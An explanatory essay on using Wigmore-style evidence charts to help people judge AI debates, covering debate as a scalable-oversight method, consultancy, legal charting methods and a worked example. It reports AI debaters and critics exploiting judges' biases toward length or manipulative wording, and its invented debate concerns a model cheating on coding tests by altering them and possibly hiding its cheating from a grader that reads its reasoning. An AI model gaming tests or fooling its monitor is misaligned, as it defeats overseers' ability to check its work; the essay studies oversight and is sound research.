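# Evidence charts for people who judge AI debates

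## AI debates, their judges and the idea of an evidence chart

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. The judge is usually a person who knows less about the subject than the debaters do, though some experiments use a weaker AI system instead. An evidence chart is a diagram, with a numbered list beside it, that links each item of evidence step by step to the claim in dispute. The American jurist John Henry Wigmore published his method for drawing one in 1913 to help lawyers reason about the facts of a trial. Like jurors, debate judges must decide between two sides that are both arguing to win, about events they did not see or a field they do not know.

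Researchers took up debate because the usual way of supervising AI systems depends on people recognising good answers. Developers commonly ask people to compare or score a system's answers, then train the system to produce the kind people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If those people cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training teaches the system to sound truthful, whether or not it is. The wider problem is called scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines as supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans.

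### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person reads the exchange and decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, a person asks where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. Bali looks better until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow both points, though they could not have raised either without the debaters.

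In that proposal the debaters chose their own answers and could even agree, so nobody had to lie. Most later experimenters have assigned one right answer and one wrong one to test whether the judge can tell them apart. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. The debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, then took turns of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlighted these quotations so that the judge knew they were verbatim. After each round the judge could ask questions, put a probability on each answer, and either stop or accept a small penalty to hear more. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words.

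Much of debate's usefulness to the judge comes from the quotations. Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the judge can't check anything, as when two debaters argue over a coin flip and nobody shows the judge the coin.

In the story debates, a debater scored log₂(p), where p was the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. The judge scored log₂ of the final probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who stopped at once therefore scored 0 if certain of the right answer and −1 if at fifty-fifty.

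When developers use debate to train a model, the judge's verdict becomes the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. A model wrote a solution as the solver, the same model attacked it as the critic, and a weaker AI judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes much less than when the judge saw the solution alone. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic's attacks grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer.

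Debate rests on the hope, in the words of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent in front of an opponent who knows just as much and needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues support this idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. In the analogy, a quick checking program replaces the human judge. If one system offers an answer and the program checks it, the pair can settle questions of the form "is there an x that the checker accepts?" With an opponent, the question becomes "is there an x that the checker still accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes?" Each further turn adds another layer to the question. With enough turns and perfect play, a quick checker can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which covers whatever a computer can solve with a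 reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy. People are not checking programs, and they said that whether the hope holds for human judges is a question for experiment.

One recent experiment gives reason for caution, even though Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate than their prior beliefs had been. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective puzzle. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, padding or logical fallacies, or to exploit readers' tendency to be swayed by what comes first. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers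 kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure applies to pre-tested manipulation.

To find out whether the opponent helps, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. A single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions and then decides. They designed it as a worst case of training on human feedback, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position. The story experiment showed a weakness of consultancy. Of the consultancies that judges got wrong, 52% involved a dishonest consultant from whom the judge never managed to extract the key evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence, but the judge then has to follow two accounts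 and the dispute between them.

### What a transcript asks of the judge

The judge of a debate has to remember what each side claimed, match each reply to the point it answers, and notice which points got no reply. If three arguments rest on the same quotation, the judge should not count them as three separate pieces of evidence.

Designers of debating software treat these as real difficulties. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes an AI debater that keeps a tree of every claim so far, marked as proposed or attacked, modelled on the notes human debaters take. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tells its AI judge to note every dropped argument and credit no argument twice. *Conch* (2025) presents a visual tool for people studying human debating competitions. Its users finished their analysis faster than two comparison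 groups, and experts liked being able to see which points speakers had introduced, dropped or modified. Of the three, *Conch* is the closest to a person judging an AI debate, but it still differs considerably because its users were analysing debates between people.

What a dropped point means depends on the rules of the debate. Competitive debaters lose credit for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues instead wanted a debater to be able to win by refuting one of the opponent's arguments and ignoring the rest, because this lets a short exchange stand in for an enormous tree of possible ones. Under their rule, silence may mean nothing. Yet Michael and colleagues suspect that a claim in a debate is believable partly because the opponent failed to refute it. A judge who has not settled which convention applies can misread a dropped point even after noticing it.

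Adding up evidence in a debate is also awkward. Irving and colleagues conceded that many judgments draw on several lines of evidence at once, while their debates were meant to follow a single line. They proposed letting one side summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They thought this would work where the considerations simply add together, but were unsure about other cases. In practice, debates have drawn on several lines anyway, as when Liu and colleagues' debates used two incriminating and two exculpatory reasons for each suspect.

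Michael and colleagues sorted the errors in the roughly two dozen human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 38% the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 21% a debater had failed to respond to the other side. Only one debate (4%) had been hard for an attentive judge to follow. At 1,000 words, then, inattention caused far more errors than complexity. Carro and colleagues' debates were even shorter, at three turns of no more than 100 words a side. Irving and colleagues worried about a debate of 100 statements whose judge can take in only three at a time, and so finds every step sound but cannot grasp the whole argument. If charts are useful in AI debate, they are more likely to help in that case than in the short exchanges that researchers have tested so far.

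The story experiment gave judges one small aid of this kind, a panel beside the transcript that listed the debaters' quotations in the order they appeared in the story, to help them fit the pieces together. The experiment compared human with AI debaters, and debate with consultancy, but it did not compare judging with and without the panel.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) made the first sustained argument for studying the judge. Irving and Askell expected debate to help a good judge reach answers beyond their own ability, but to make a biased judge more biased. There was a threshold somewhere between the two, and nobody knew which side of it most people were on. They called for experiments on whether training could help, and suggested argument mapping, the family of box-and-arrow diagrams that includes evidence charts, as one candidate. They also described an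 informal debate they had held about theoretical computer science. The layperson judging it misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater didn't correct the misunderstanding because they were unaware of it. Letting the judge ask questions throughout fixed the problem in a second debate. A diagram drawn by the judge might also have exposed the misunderstanding, but they did not try one.

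### Wigmore's complaint and his answer

Wigmore taught at Northwestern University and wrote the treatise on evidence that American lawyers relied on for decades. In the preface to his casebook *Select Cases on the Law of Evidence*, Wigmore (1913) divided the subject into admissibility and proof. Admissibility covers the rules by which a trial judge lets evidence in or keeps it out. Proof is the reasoning that leads from the admitted evidence, piece by piece and then as a whole, to a belief about what happened. Law schools taught admissibility, but Wigmore complained that proof, which he considered the culminating process of the trial, had "never been systematically studied in law schools".

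Wigmore wanted a method for saying in words why a body of evidence persuades us, and how our conclusion would have changed if part of it had been different. *The Logic of Forensic Proof* (Roberts and Aitken, 2014) quotes passages in which he argues that this is hard because nobody can hold many ideas in mind at once. People cope by reducing each group of facts to a single idea and then weighing those ideas against one another. Wigmore proposed doing this reduction on paper. Each alleged fact becomes a numbered shape, lines show which facts support or weaken which, and a key list gives the proposition behind each number.

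*Wigmore's Chart Method* (Goodwin, 2000) reproduces part of a chart Wigmore made for the trial of Umilian, whom prosecutors accused of murdering his fellow worker Jedrusik. Proposition 8 on the key list is that Umilian felt a murderous desire for revenge. Proposition 9 supports it with the claim that Jedrusik had tried to stop Umilian's marriage by falsely accusing him of planning bigamy. Proposition 18 is that the marriage went ahead in the end, so the grudge should have faded. Lawyers call this explaining away, since it accepts the insult but disputes what followed from it. Proposition 19 is a reply to 18, that the two men still met every day, so the insult must have rankled. A reader of the chart can see that the motive rests on a grudge, that the grudge has an innocent reading, and that there is a reply to that reading.

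A Wigmore chart shows how the person who drew it reasons. Wigmore did not think it could settle a case, and wrote that it "need not show us what our belief ought to be". He called the method provisional and invited others to find a better one. Few lawyers took notice, and the revival that scholars began in the 1980s has stayed mostly in universities.

Goodwin observes that the method suits trials because an opposing advocate is there to expose bad reasoning, and because every line on the chart should end in something the jurors have seen or heard for themselves, such as a witness's testimony. AI debate also has an opposing advocate. Certified quotations can serve as testimony, but in a debate without them, the lowest level of the chart consists of the debaters' own assertions.

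### Screening arguments and charting them

Earlier comparisons between AI debate and evidence law have mostly concerned admissibility, the half of evidence law that Wigmore thought lawyers overstudied. Cullen O'Keefe's *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* starts from the fact that courts have long held high-stakes arguments in front of human fact-finders. The US Federal Rules of Evidence admit relevant evidence by default, and evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case any more or less probable. Most of the remaining law consists of exceptions. Rule 403 lets a court exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value. Other rules restrict arguments from a person's character, out-of-court statements, and attacks on a witness's credibility that draw on past convictions or religious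 beliefs. Many of these exceptions exist because fact-finders make mistakes. O'Keefe suggests adapting them to AI debate, either by training debaters not to make certain kinds of argument or by having a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees them.

A reader of the post asked why anyone should think the rules of evidence have moved towards truth over time. They might have evolved to serve the legal system's other purposes, and the people who revised them might have been wrong about what misleads a jury. O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' declared aim, that the low bar for relevance fits that aim, and that most of the exclusions make sense because people handle probability imperfectly. The system's other goals mostly enter elsewhere, for example through time limits on lawsuits and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A few evidence rules do sacrifice truth,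 such as the privilege that protects what clients tell their attorneys, but courts read those narrowly. This reply answers the first half of the objection better than the second, because it mainly explains what the rules are for. Whether keeping character evidence from jurors makes their verdicts more accurate is a factual question, and O'Keefe cites no experiment on it.

A screen limits what reaches the judge. If the mediator removes a good argument by mistake, the judge has no way of knowing, so screening is only as trustworthy as the mediator. A chart leaves the transcript whole and shows how its parts connect, so a judge who doubts where an argument has been placed can check the transcript. But a chart cannot undo the effect of a padded or jargon-filled speech that the judge has already read. The word limit that Kenton and colleagues imposed is a very crude screen, and they acknowledged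 that it sometimes kept the critic from explaining a flaw clearly enough. Roberts and Aitken describe a trend in common law courts away from screening and towards letting fact-finders hear more, with warnings about how they may use it. This makes the reasoning that Wigmore wanted lawyers to study more important.

Searches found no published trial in which people used an evidence chart to judge AI debates. The case for charts therefore has to draw on law, education and intelligence analysis, and on debate experiments that were designed to test something else.

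## The symbols of a Wigmore chart and the simpler versions

Each number on a Wigmore chart stands for a claim, and the shape around it shows what kind of claim it is. A square marks testimony, the fact that a witness said something, whether or not it is true. A circle marks any other claimed fact. A triangle on its side marks either an explanation, which explains evidence away, or a reply that rules out the explanation and so corroborates the original claim.

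Support runs upwards, so the witnesses are at the bottom of the page and the main claim is at the top. An explanation sits to the left of the claim it weakens, and the reply to it sits to the right. A reader goes up the page to follow an argument and across to see what the other side could say.

Wigmore added many smaller marks. A doubled arrowhead meant a strong step and a question mark a weak one. A dot inside a shape recorded belief, and a shape with a missing side showed that the fact counted against the main claim. Roberts and Aitken count twenty-two symbols just for judgements of strength, and Goodwin observes that Wigmore did not use many of these marks himself.

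### Reading the Umilian chart

Franciszek Umilian and Casimer Jedrusik were labourers on the same farm in Granby, Massachusetts. Jedrusik disappeared on 31 December 1899, and his headless body was found in an unused well the following April. Umilian was convicted of first-degree murder, and Knowlton (1901) decided the appeal for the state's highest court in *Commonwealth vs. Franciszek Umilian*. Wigmore worked from a report of the appeal, so he often couldn't name the witnesses to a fact and noted only that they existed.

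The sketch below shows most of the branch about motive. Round brackets stand for circles, square brackets for squares and angle brackets for triangles.

```
    <18> ------------- (8) ------------- <19>    <20>
      ^                 ^                  ^       ^
   [18.1]              (9)              [19.1]  [20.1]
                        ^
            +-------+---+---+-------+
          (10)    (12)    (14)    (16)
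            ^       ^       ^       ^
          [11]    [13]    [15]    [17]
```

At the bottom, witnesses say that a priest received a letter claiming Umilian already had a family in the old country (10). They say that Jedrusik wrote it under a false name (12), that the priest told Umilian and refused for a time to perform his wedding (14), and that the letter was untrue (16). A single line joins these four claims because they work together. If Jedrusik did not write the letter, or Umilian never heard of it, Umilian had no reason to resent Jedrusik over it. The four claims support the false accusation (9), which in turn supports the murderous desire for revenge (8).

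The objection that the anger should have faded after the marriage (18) is to the left of 8. Two replies are to the right: daily contact sustained the anger (19), and Umilian's wife stayed on at the farm, so jealousy probably continued (20).

The sketch leaves out other evidence of hostility. Umilian made threats (21), and on the day Jedrusik disappeared, Umilian accused him of stealing from their employer (23). Wigmore notes in his key list that nothing showed this accusation to be false, so it may not have been malicious (25). The branch that Goodwin reproduces has no reply to 25, so a reader can see at once that this doubt is still open.

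The replies on the right are easy to misread. In *Visualizing Carneades Argument Graphs*, Gordon (2007) redrew the chart for Carneades, a computer model that works out which claims hold up against opposing arguments, and entered 19 and 20 as separate arguments for 8. In the worked example, the claim of a false accusation (9) fails, but the model still accepts the murderous feeling (8) because 19 and 20 are each stronger than 18. Without the accusation, though, there was no resentment for daily contact (19) to keep alive. Proposition 19 makes sense only as an answer to 18, so a chart for beginners should show which doubt each reply answers.

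### Testing a step by its doubts or by its rule

Goodwin illustrates Wigmore's central idea with an example adapted from the Roman teacher Quintilian, in which someone argues that a man was involved in a stabbing because there is blood on his cloak. One way to test this inference is to write out the generalisation behind it, that people with bloody cloaks have probably been involved in stabbings. Goodwin finds that this only confuses matters, because few of us have much experience of bloody cloaks, and what experience we have suggests that the generalisation is false.

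Wigmore lists the innocent explanations for the blood and checks whether anything rules them out. The man might have sacrificed a chicken, but his neighbour testifies that he is an atheist and never sacrifices. He might have had a nosebleed, but a doctor examined his nose and found it sound. On the chart, the chicken and the nosebleed go on the left, the two denials go on the right, and squares for the neighbour and the doctor go beneath the denials. The strength of the inference depends on how well it withstands doubts like these. Goodwin reports, from teaching experience rather than an experiment, that this method works well with students.

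Wigmore gave two reasons for leaving generalisations out of a chart. Advocates seldom state them, so a chart that included them would misreport the argument. Writing one down also only replaces one question with another, because the court must then decide whether to accept it. He made an exception where someone could support the generalisation with evidence, as when an expert testifies that nobody could have seen clearly from where a witness stood.

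Scholars disagree about whether Wigmore wanted people to record generalisations. Schum (2013), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, says he suggested it. Goodwin, answering an earlier paper of Schum's, quotes Wigmore as saying that doing so "would be useless". Roberts and Aitken, who favour writing generalisations out, complain that Wigmore left them unexamined in his own charts, which fits Goodwin's reading better.

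Most later schemes do include the rule. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin published the best known one in 1958. In his leading example, as Gordon redraws it, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the datum, or starting fact, is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the rule that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. A statute is the backing for the warrant, and there is an exception if Harry has become an American citizen. Prakken, Reed and Walton (2003) studied how modern mapping software could handle Wigmore's charts, and they too found generalisations crucial. Bex (2021), in *Argumentation and Evidence*, likewise treats an argument as a series of steps made with the help of general rules.

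Writing out the rule suits Harry's case because anyone can look the rule up. It can also expose an unsupported step that a list of doubts misses. Prakken, in *Analysing reasoning about evidence with formal models of argumentation*, spells out the generalisation behind Umilian's motive: if one person falsely tries to prevent another's marriage, this tends to create "a revengeful murderous emotion". That is surely too strong, since most people in Umilian's position would be furious without wanting to kill anyone. Wigmore's branch includes a doubt about whether the anger lasted, but none about whether such an insult makes people murderous.

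If nobody thinks of a doubt, nothing on the page shows that it is missing, and the step looks sound. Most readers can think of chickens and nosebleeds unaided, but a person judging a debate about medicine or computer code may have no idea what else could have produced a result. In a debate, the opponent should supply those doubts, so Wigmore's method is less demanding for the judge than for a lawyer working alone. But where a step depends on specialist knowledge, the judge also needs to see the rule and ask where it comes from, which is close to the exception Wigmore made for experts.

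### The four moves of a dispute

Wigmore also sorted courtroom argument into four moves, which Roberts and Aitken set out. One side asserts a fact, and the other side can explain it, deny it or offer a rival fact. A defendant who says "I did stab him, but in self-defence" is explaining the fact, and one who says "I was not there" is denying it. A defendant accused of a shooting who says they have never had access to a gun is offering a rival fact.

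All four can appear in an AI debate. Suppose two systems are arguing about whether the captain in a story knew that someone had sabotaged the ship. One asserts that he did, and quotes his order to prepare the lifeboats. The other could explain the order by pointing out that he gives it before every storm. It could deny that he gave the order and argue that the first officer is speaking in that passage. Or it could bring in a rival fact, such as his astonishment in a later scene when he hears of the sabotage. Where software certifies the quotations, as in the story debates that Michael and colleagues ran, neither side can deny that the words are in the text, so a denial has to be about who spoke them or what they mean.

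The judge should distinguish these moves, or they will mistake a successful explanation for proof of the opposite answer. In Prakken's terms, rebutting an argument means arguing for an incompatible conclusion, and undercutting it means arguing that the evidence does not support the conclusion in this case. The captain's astonishment rebuts the claim that he knew, so the judge has to weigh it against the lifeboat order. The point about storms only undercuts the argument from the order. If it is right, the order is not evidence of sabotage, but the captain may still have known.

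Roberts and Aitken draw explanations, denials and rival facts all as horizontal lines leading away from the prosecution's vertical argument. This suits a criminal trial, where the defence needs only to raise a reasonable doubt. Debaters usually carry equal burdens of proof, so a judge who puts one debater's answer at the top of the chart subordinates the other's evidence. Anderson, Schum and Twining accept this arrangement in *The chart method* (2005), a chapter of their textbook. They hold that every relevant proposition tends to support or negate a single main claim, and that the chart-maker should build the best case for each side within one structure. The arrangement works less well when the other side has a complete rival theory, which matters most when the judge reaches a verdict.

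### Two simpler versions

Roberts and Aitken advise using about ten symbols. They drop all the strength marks, because a diagram of how claims connect does not calculate how strongly anyone should believe them. They also drop the marks showing which side offered a fact, since the direction of the line already shows this. They keep the square for testimony, because fact-finders hear testimony directly and can always ask whether the witness is honest and reliable. Goodwin would make much the same cuts and keep the squares and the horizontal triangles.

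Roberts and Aitken also want every line of argument to end in a mark that shows why it can stop there. Without one, the argument is unsupported. An infinity sign (∞) means the fact-finder saw or heard the evidence in court, and a paragraph sign (¶) means the court accepts the fact without proof. G marks a generalisation, and A, which they added to Wigmore's set, marks an assumption.

*Turning a graphical method of evidential reasoning into an operational tool* (Leclerc, Vergès and Vial, 2022) describes a different version for training French magistrates. It has three levels. Squares at the bottom hold pieces of evidence, circles above them hold relevant facts, and circles above those hold decisive facts. Leclerc and colleagues suggest five to ten decisive facts. In one stabbing case, the decisive fact that the defendant had no weapon rests on two relevant facts: he did not usually carry one,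 and the police found none where he slept. The evidence for these is his cousin's statement, his own statement and the police record. Leclerc and colleagues chose the names of the levels because terms such as "penultimate" and "probandum" had baffled the magistrates.

They keep the strength marks, which Roberts and Aitken drop. One dot means a strong conviction, two dots a very strong one, and a question mark a weak one. The magistrate works down from the decisive facts to the evidence, then back up, adding a degree of belief at each level.

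They also have magistrates write down their own generalisations. In the stabbing case, police found a wet floor and a mop in the defendant's home at one in the morning. The sample chart includes the generalisations that mopping at that hour suggests an attempt to remove traces, and that denying it makes the defendant look even more suspicious. Generalisations are easier to challenge once they are written down. A test for cleaned-up blood was negative, and the defendant had been so drunk that he might not have remembered mopping. The trial court convicted him and the appeal court acquitted him.

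The two versions use some of the same signs for different things. Leclerc and colleagues use ¶ for the judge's own generalisation and > for something that lowers belief in a piece of evidence. Roberts and Aitken use > for an opponent's explanation. People who share charts therefore need a legend, and plain letters are less likely to be misread than signs.

### A minimal set for debate judges

Someone judging an AI debate can manage with fewer symbols than either version uses. The set below draws on legal scholarship and teaching, and nobody has tested it on debate judges.

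| Mark | Meaning | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Square | Something the judge can check, such as a certified quotation | Shows which arguments end in evidence |
| Circle | Any other claim | Lets the judge accept a quotation but doubt what a debater infers from it |
| Upward arrow | One claim supports another | Shows the order of the reasoning |
| Joined arrows | Claims that work only together | If one fails, the step fails |
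| Branch to the left | A doubt about a claim or step | Keeps objections next to what they attack |
| Branch to the right, with the doubt's number | A reply to that doubt | Stops a reply from passing as a separate argument |
| A | Only a debater's word supports this | Exposes arguments with nothing beneath them |
| G | The general rule behind a step | Needed where the step is technical or a debater disputes it |

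A judge can drop the triangles because, as Gordon points out, their position already conveys the same information. The square replaces ∞, and treating common knowledge as a G makes ¶ unnecessary. Strength marks are best left off the first drawing because they mix what the debaters argued with what the judge thinks of it. The key list can record who made each claim and in which turn, and whether an objection is an explanation, a denial or a rival fact. The French levels need no symbols, but their limited row of decisive facts near the top is worth copying.

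The square covers less here than in Wigmore's charts. There, a witness's testimony gets a square because the witness may have seen what happened. A debater is more like an advocate, so its unsupported claims get an A. In the debate about the captain, the lifeboat quotation gets a square. The objection that he gives this order before every storm goes on the left, marked A until the debater quotes a passage in which he gives it before another storm.

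## Charting a debate transcript step by step

*Analysis of Evidence* (Anderson, Schum and Twining, 2005) gives beginners seven steps for charting a case: settle the standpoint, word the main claim, divide it into sub-claims, choose theories of the case, record the data, build the chart and key list, and refine the result. Roberts and Aitken explain each step with examples from criminal trials. They expect people to follow the steps in order but to go back and forth between the theories, the data and the chart. The steps come from teaching law, and nobody has tested the adaptation to AI debate that follows.

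### An invented debate

This example is invented. A lab measures how often its model cheats on coding tasks, for instance by altering the tests that check its code. It runs the model once on each of 400 tasks, trains it with method M, and runs it once more on each task. The cheating rate falls from 20% to 8%. Two AI systems debate whether M caused the fall.

The format follows the short debates of Carro and colleagues, in which both debaters write at the same time. Each debater must defend its assigned position throughout, so the judge can learn nothing from a refusal to concede. The example adds certified quotations (in italics) from the lab's paper. Both debaters can read the paper and the lab's records, but the judge sees only what they quote.

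| Round | Debater A: M caused the fall | Debater B: something else did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The counts are plain: *the grader flagged 80 of 400 runs before M and 32 of 400 after*. The measure was the same, since *one automated grader scored both sets of runs*. The test was fair too, because *test tasks were written separately from training tasks*. | The test was not fair. The appendix lists *twelve tasks that appear in both the training set and the test set*, so the model had practised those. The grader is also weak, because it *judges each run from the model's written reasoning*. A model trained with M may have learned to cheat without writing about it. |
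| 2 | Twelve tasks are 3% of the test. An overlap that small cannot take the rate from 20% to 8%. | One grader is not one standard. The lab rewrote the grader's instructions between the two sets of runs, and the new wording excuses things the old wording caught. As for the shared tasks, once test tasks leak into training, the whole result is spoiled. |
| 3 | My opponent quotes nothing to show that the instructions changed. The paper is clear that *one automated grader scored both sets of runs*. The improvement was also broad: *flagged runs fell in all eight task groups*. | Nobody has denied the overlap. A lab that lets test tasks into its training data has probably made other mistakes, so its figures deserve no trust. |

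### Step 1: settle the standpoint

Roberts and Aitken suggest that chart-makers ask who they are, what stage the case has reached, what information they can get, and what they want to find out. The last question matters most for a debate judge, because the judge could be deciding which debater argued better or what happened to the model.

The choice affects what the judge may add. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* instructs its AI judge not to introduce its own arguments or evidence. That is fair when scoring a contest, but a judge who wants the right answer must be free to do a calculation that neither debater did. Roberts and Aitken advise beginners to think like a historian asking what happened, which suits AI debate because its purpose is to find the truth. The judge may add a bad argument, so the key list should show which entries are the judge's own.

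If the key list fills up with remarks such as "B sounds evasive", the judge has gone back to scoring the contest.

### Step 2: word the main claim

"M caused the fall" could mean that M caused all of the fall or any part of it. Under the first reading, B wins by showing that a single run changed for some other reason, and under the second, A wins just as easily. The judge in this example takes it to mean that M caused more than half of the fall. A judge who can ask whoever set the question which reading they meant should do so. Otherwise, it is best to choose a reading before the debate starts, because a judge who chooses afterwards may be tempted to favour the more likeable side.

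Roberts and Aitken list ten claims that are similar to "A murdered V", including that the evidence proves it beyond reasonable doubt and that the jury properly convicted A. Each needs different evidence, and people switch from one to another without noticing. In the M debate, the judge could start judging "M reduces cheating in general" or "the lab's paper is sound" instead of the claim being debated. B encourages the second switch in its final turn, but a careless lab may still have found a method that works.

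The judge can keep the main claim at the top of the page and reread it after finishing each branch. If the branch would settle a different question, the claim being argued has changed.

### Step 3: divide it into sub-claims

Roberts and Aitken divide a murder charge into four sub-claims: the victim is dead, the accused caused the death, the accused did so intentionally, and there was no lawful excuse. Each is necessary, and together they are enough to establish murder.

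The M debate suggests three sub-claims: the rates are as reported, the grader did not change, and the test tasks were not in the training data. Even if all three are true, M could have had no effect if the lab also gave the model more time per task in the second set of runs. Neither debater discusses this possibility, so the judge adds a fourth entry, that nothing else relevant changed, and marks it as an assumption. Chance does not need an entry because a gap of 48 runs is more than four standard errors, which makes sampling noise a very unlikely explanation.

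It makes sense for a judge to derive the sub-claims from the question first, then note which ones the debaters contest. Taking them from what the debaters argue about is quicker and directs attention to the real dispute. *Outlines, chronologies, and narrative* (2005), another chapter of *Analysis of Evidence*, lists four sub-claims for the prosecution of O. J. Simpson and identifies only one, that it was Simpson who caused the death, as the central dispute. But both debaters can overlook something, as they do in this debate. Roberts and Aitken think the top of the chart is the part most worth the effort, since it takes little time and often exposes a gap.

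### Step 4: choose the theories

A theory of the case is a short statement of what happened that would settle the main claim if true. Debater A's theory is that M made the model cheat less and nothing else changed enough to matter. Debater B offers three theories: the model had practised some of the tasks, the grader became more lenient, or the model learned to hide its cheating.

The judge has to decide how many theories to chart. Anderson and colleagues recommend concentrating on the strongest ones for each side, which may be the only option with a long transcript. In a debate of six short turns, the judge can chart all of them. Doing so is worthwhile here because B's theories are compatible. Each might explain part of the fall, and those parts would add up.

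*The chart method* notes that sub-claims usually need rewording once there is a provisional theory, and the third one does. B's quotation shows that twelve test tasks were in the training data, so the sub-claim is false as worded, and a judge who took it literally would have to rule against A however little those tasks mattered. The judge rewords it as "most of the fall remains when the shared tasks are left out". This is allowed because the sub-claim is only there to help decide the main claim, which hasn't changed. The key list keeps the old wording so that anyone can check the change.

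Palmer's *A Proof-oriented Model of Evidence Teaching* (2002) describes a simpler order of work for large law classes in Melbourne. Students read the file, prepare a chronology, write out the prosecution's theory as a story, and only then list the facts in issue and the evidence for each. A chronology helps people spot gaps and possible connections when they are reconstructing events from many witness statements. But the only question of timing in the M debate is whether the lab rewrote the grader's instructions between the two sets of runs, so a note in the margin is enough.

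### Step 5: record the data

Roberts and Aitken report that many students begin by trying to list every proposition and everything that might follow from it, and are soon overwhelmed. They say 20 or 30 propositions can be enough for real progress, while a fairly full analysis of a decided case may take 250 to 300. A judge can record every claim in a short debate, but should number an inference only if it leads to a sub-claim or a debater disputes it.

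It is easiest to record claims in transcript order, so that none gets lost, and sort them by sub-claim afterwards. According to *Methods of analysis* (2005), also from the textbook, records made for analysis usually differ from records made for later use.

Each entry should be one statement that can be true or false, and should go no further than its source. Roberts and Aitken point out that "D murdered V" does not imply that the two were in the same place, since D might have posted a poisoned letter. Similarly, "the grader flagged 32 runs" does not imply that the model cheated in 32 runs. The key list has a separate entry for each of these statements, and B's objection about hidden cheating concerns the inference from the first to the second.

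**Points that rest on a debater's word.** B asserts that the lab rewrote the grader's instructions, but quotes nothing. Roberts and Aitken show how much there is to check even when one person tells another the time. The speaker must believe what they say, know how to read a watch, have read it correctly this time, and have an accurate watch. A debater assigned to one side may not believe what it says, so the entry gets an A, the mark for an unsupported claim.

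A's complaint that B has no quotation doesn't need a separate entry, because the mark already records the missing quotation. Such complaints may be routine, since *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) prompts debaters to point out missing quotations when relevant. A verified quotation can still mislead. A's quotation about separately written tasks is accurate but leaves out the twelve exceptions.

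**Dropped points.** In round 1, B suggests that the model may have learned to hide its cheating. A never replies, despite having two more turns, and B never mentions it again. Under the rules in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), debaters may ignore an objection, and others may keep raising important objections that remain unanswered. The judge should record both silences and treat neither as a concession. If a point is first made in round 3, the opponent has no turn left to answer it, so the key list marks it "last round".

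**Evidence that nobody produced.** The lab must have had a result for each task to count 80 and 32 flagged runs, and its automated grader must have had instructions. Neither debater quotes these records, although both could read them. They go on the key list marked N, for "not produced", a symbol added to the minimal set. Anderson and colleagues discuss the completeness of evidence as part of its weight, so gaps like these deserve an entry. Because it is always possible to imagine more evidence, an N should be something that almost certainly exists and would help settle a numbered doubt. An N supports neither side, so a conclusion that rests on an N alone is unsupported.

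### Step 6: build the key list and chart together

As in the Umilian sketch, round brackets stand for circles and square brackets for squares. G marks a general rule. The letter A here also marks the judge's own assumptions and does not refer to debater A.

| No. | Proposition | Source and status |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | Training with M caused most of the fall in cheating. | Main claim |
| (2) | The model cheated in about 80 of 400 runs before M and about 32 of 400 after. | Sub-claim |
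| (3) | The grader applied the same standard to both sets of runs. | Sub-claim; first worded "the grader did not change" |
| (4) | Most of the fall remains when the shared tasks are left out. | Sub-claim; first worded "the test tasks were not in the training data" |
| (5A) | Nothing else that affects cheating changed between the two sets of runs. | Judge's assumption |
| (6) | The grader flagged 80 of 400 runs before M and 32 of 400 after. | Debater A, round 1 |
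| [7] | The lab's paper gives those counts. | Debater A, round 1, quotation |
| (8) | After M, the grader misses cheating that it would have caught before. | Debater B, round 1; unanswered and not repeated |
| [9] | The grader judges each run from the model's written reasoning. | Debater B, round 1, quotation |
| (10A) | M taught the model to cheat without writing about it. | Debater B, round 1, offered as a possibility |
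| (11) | The lab's figures are unreliable. | Debater B, last round |
| (12G) | A lab that lets test tasks into its training data has probably made other mistakes. | Debater B, last round |
| [13] | One automated grader scored both sets of runs. | Debater A, rounds 1 and 3, quotation |
| (14A) | The lab rewrote the grader's instructions between the two sets of runs, and the new wording is more lenient. | Debater B, round 2, no quotation |
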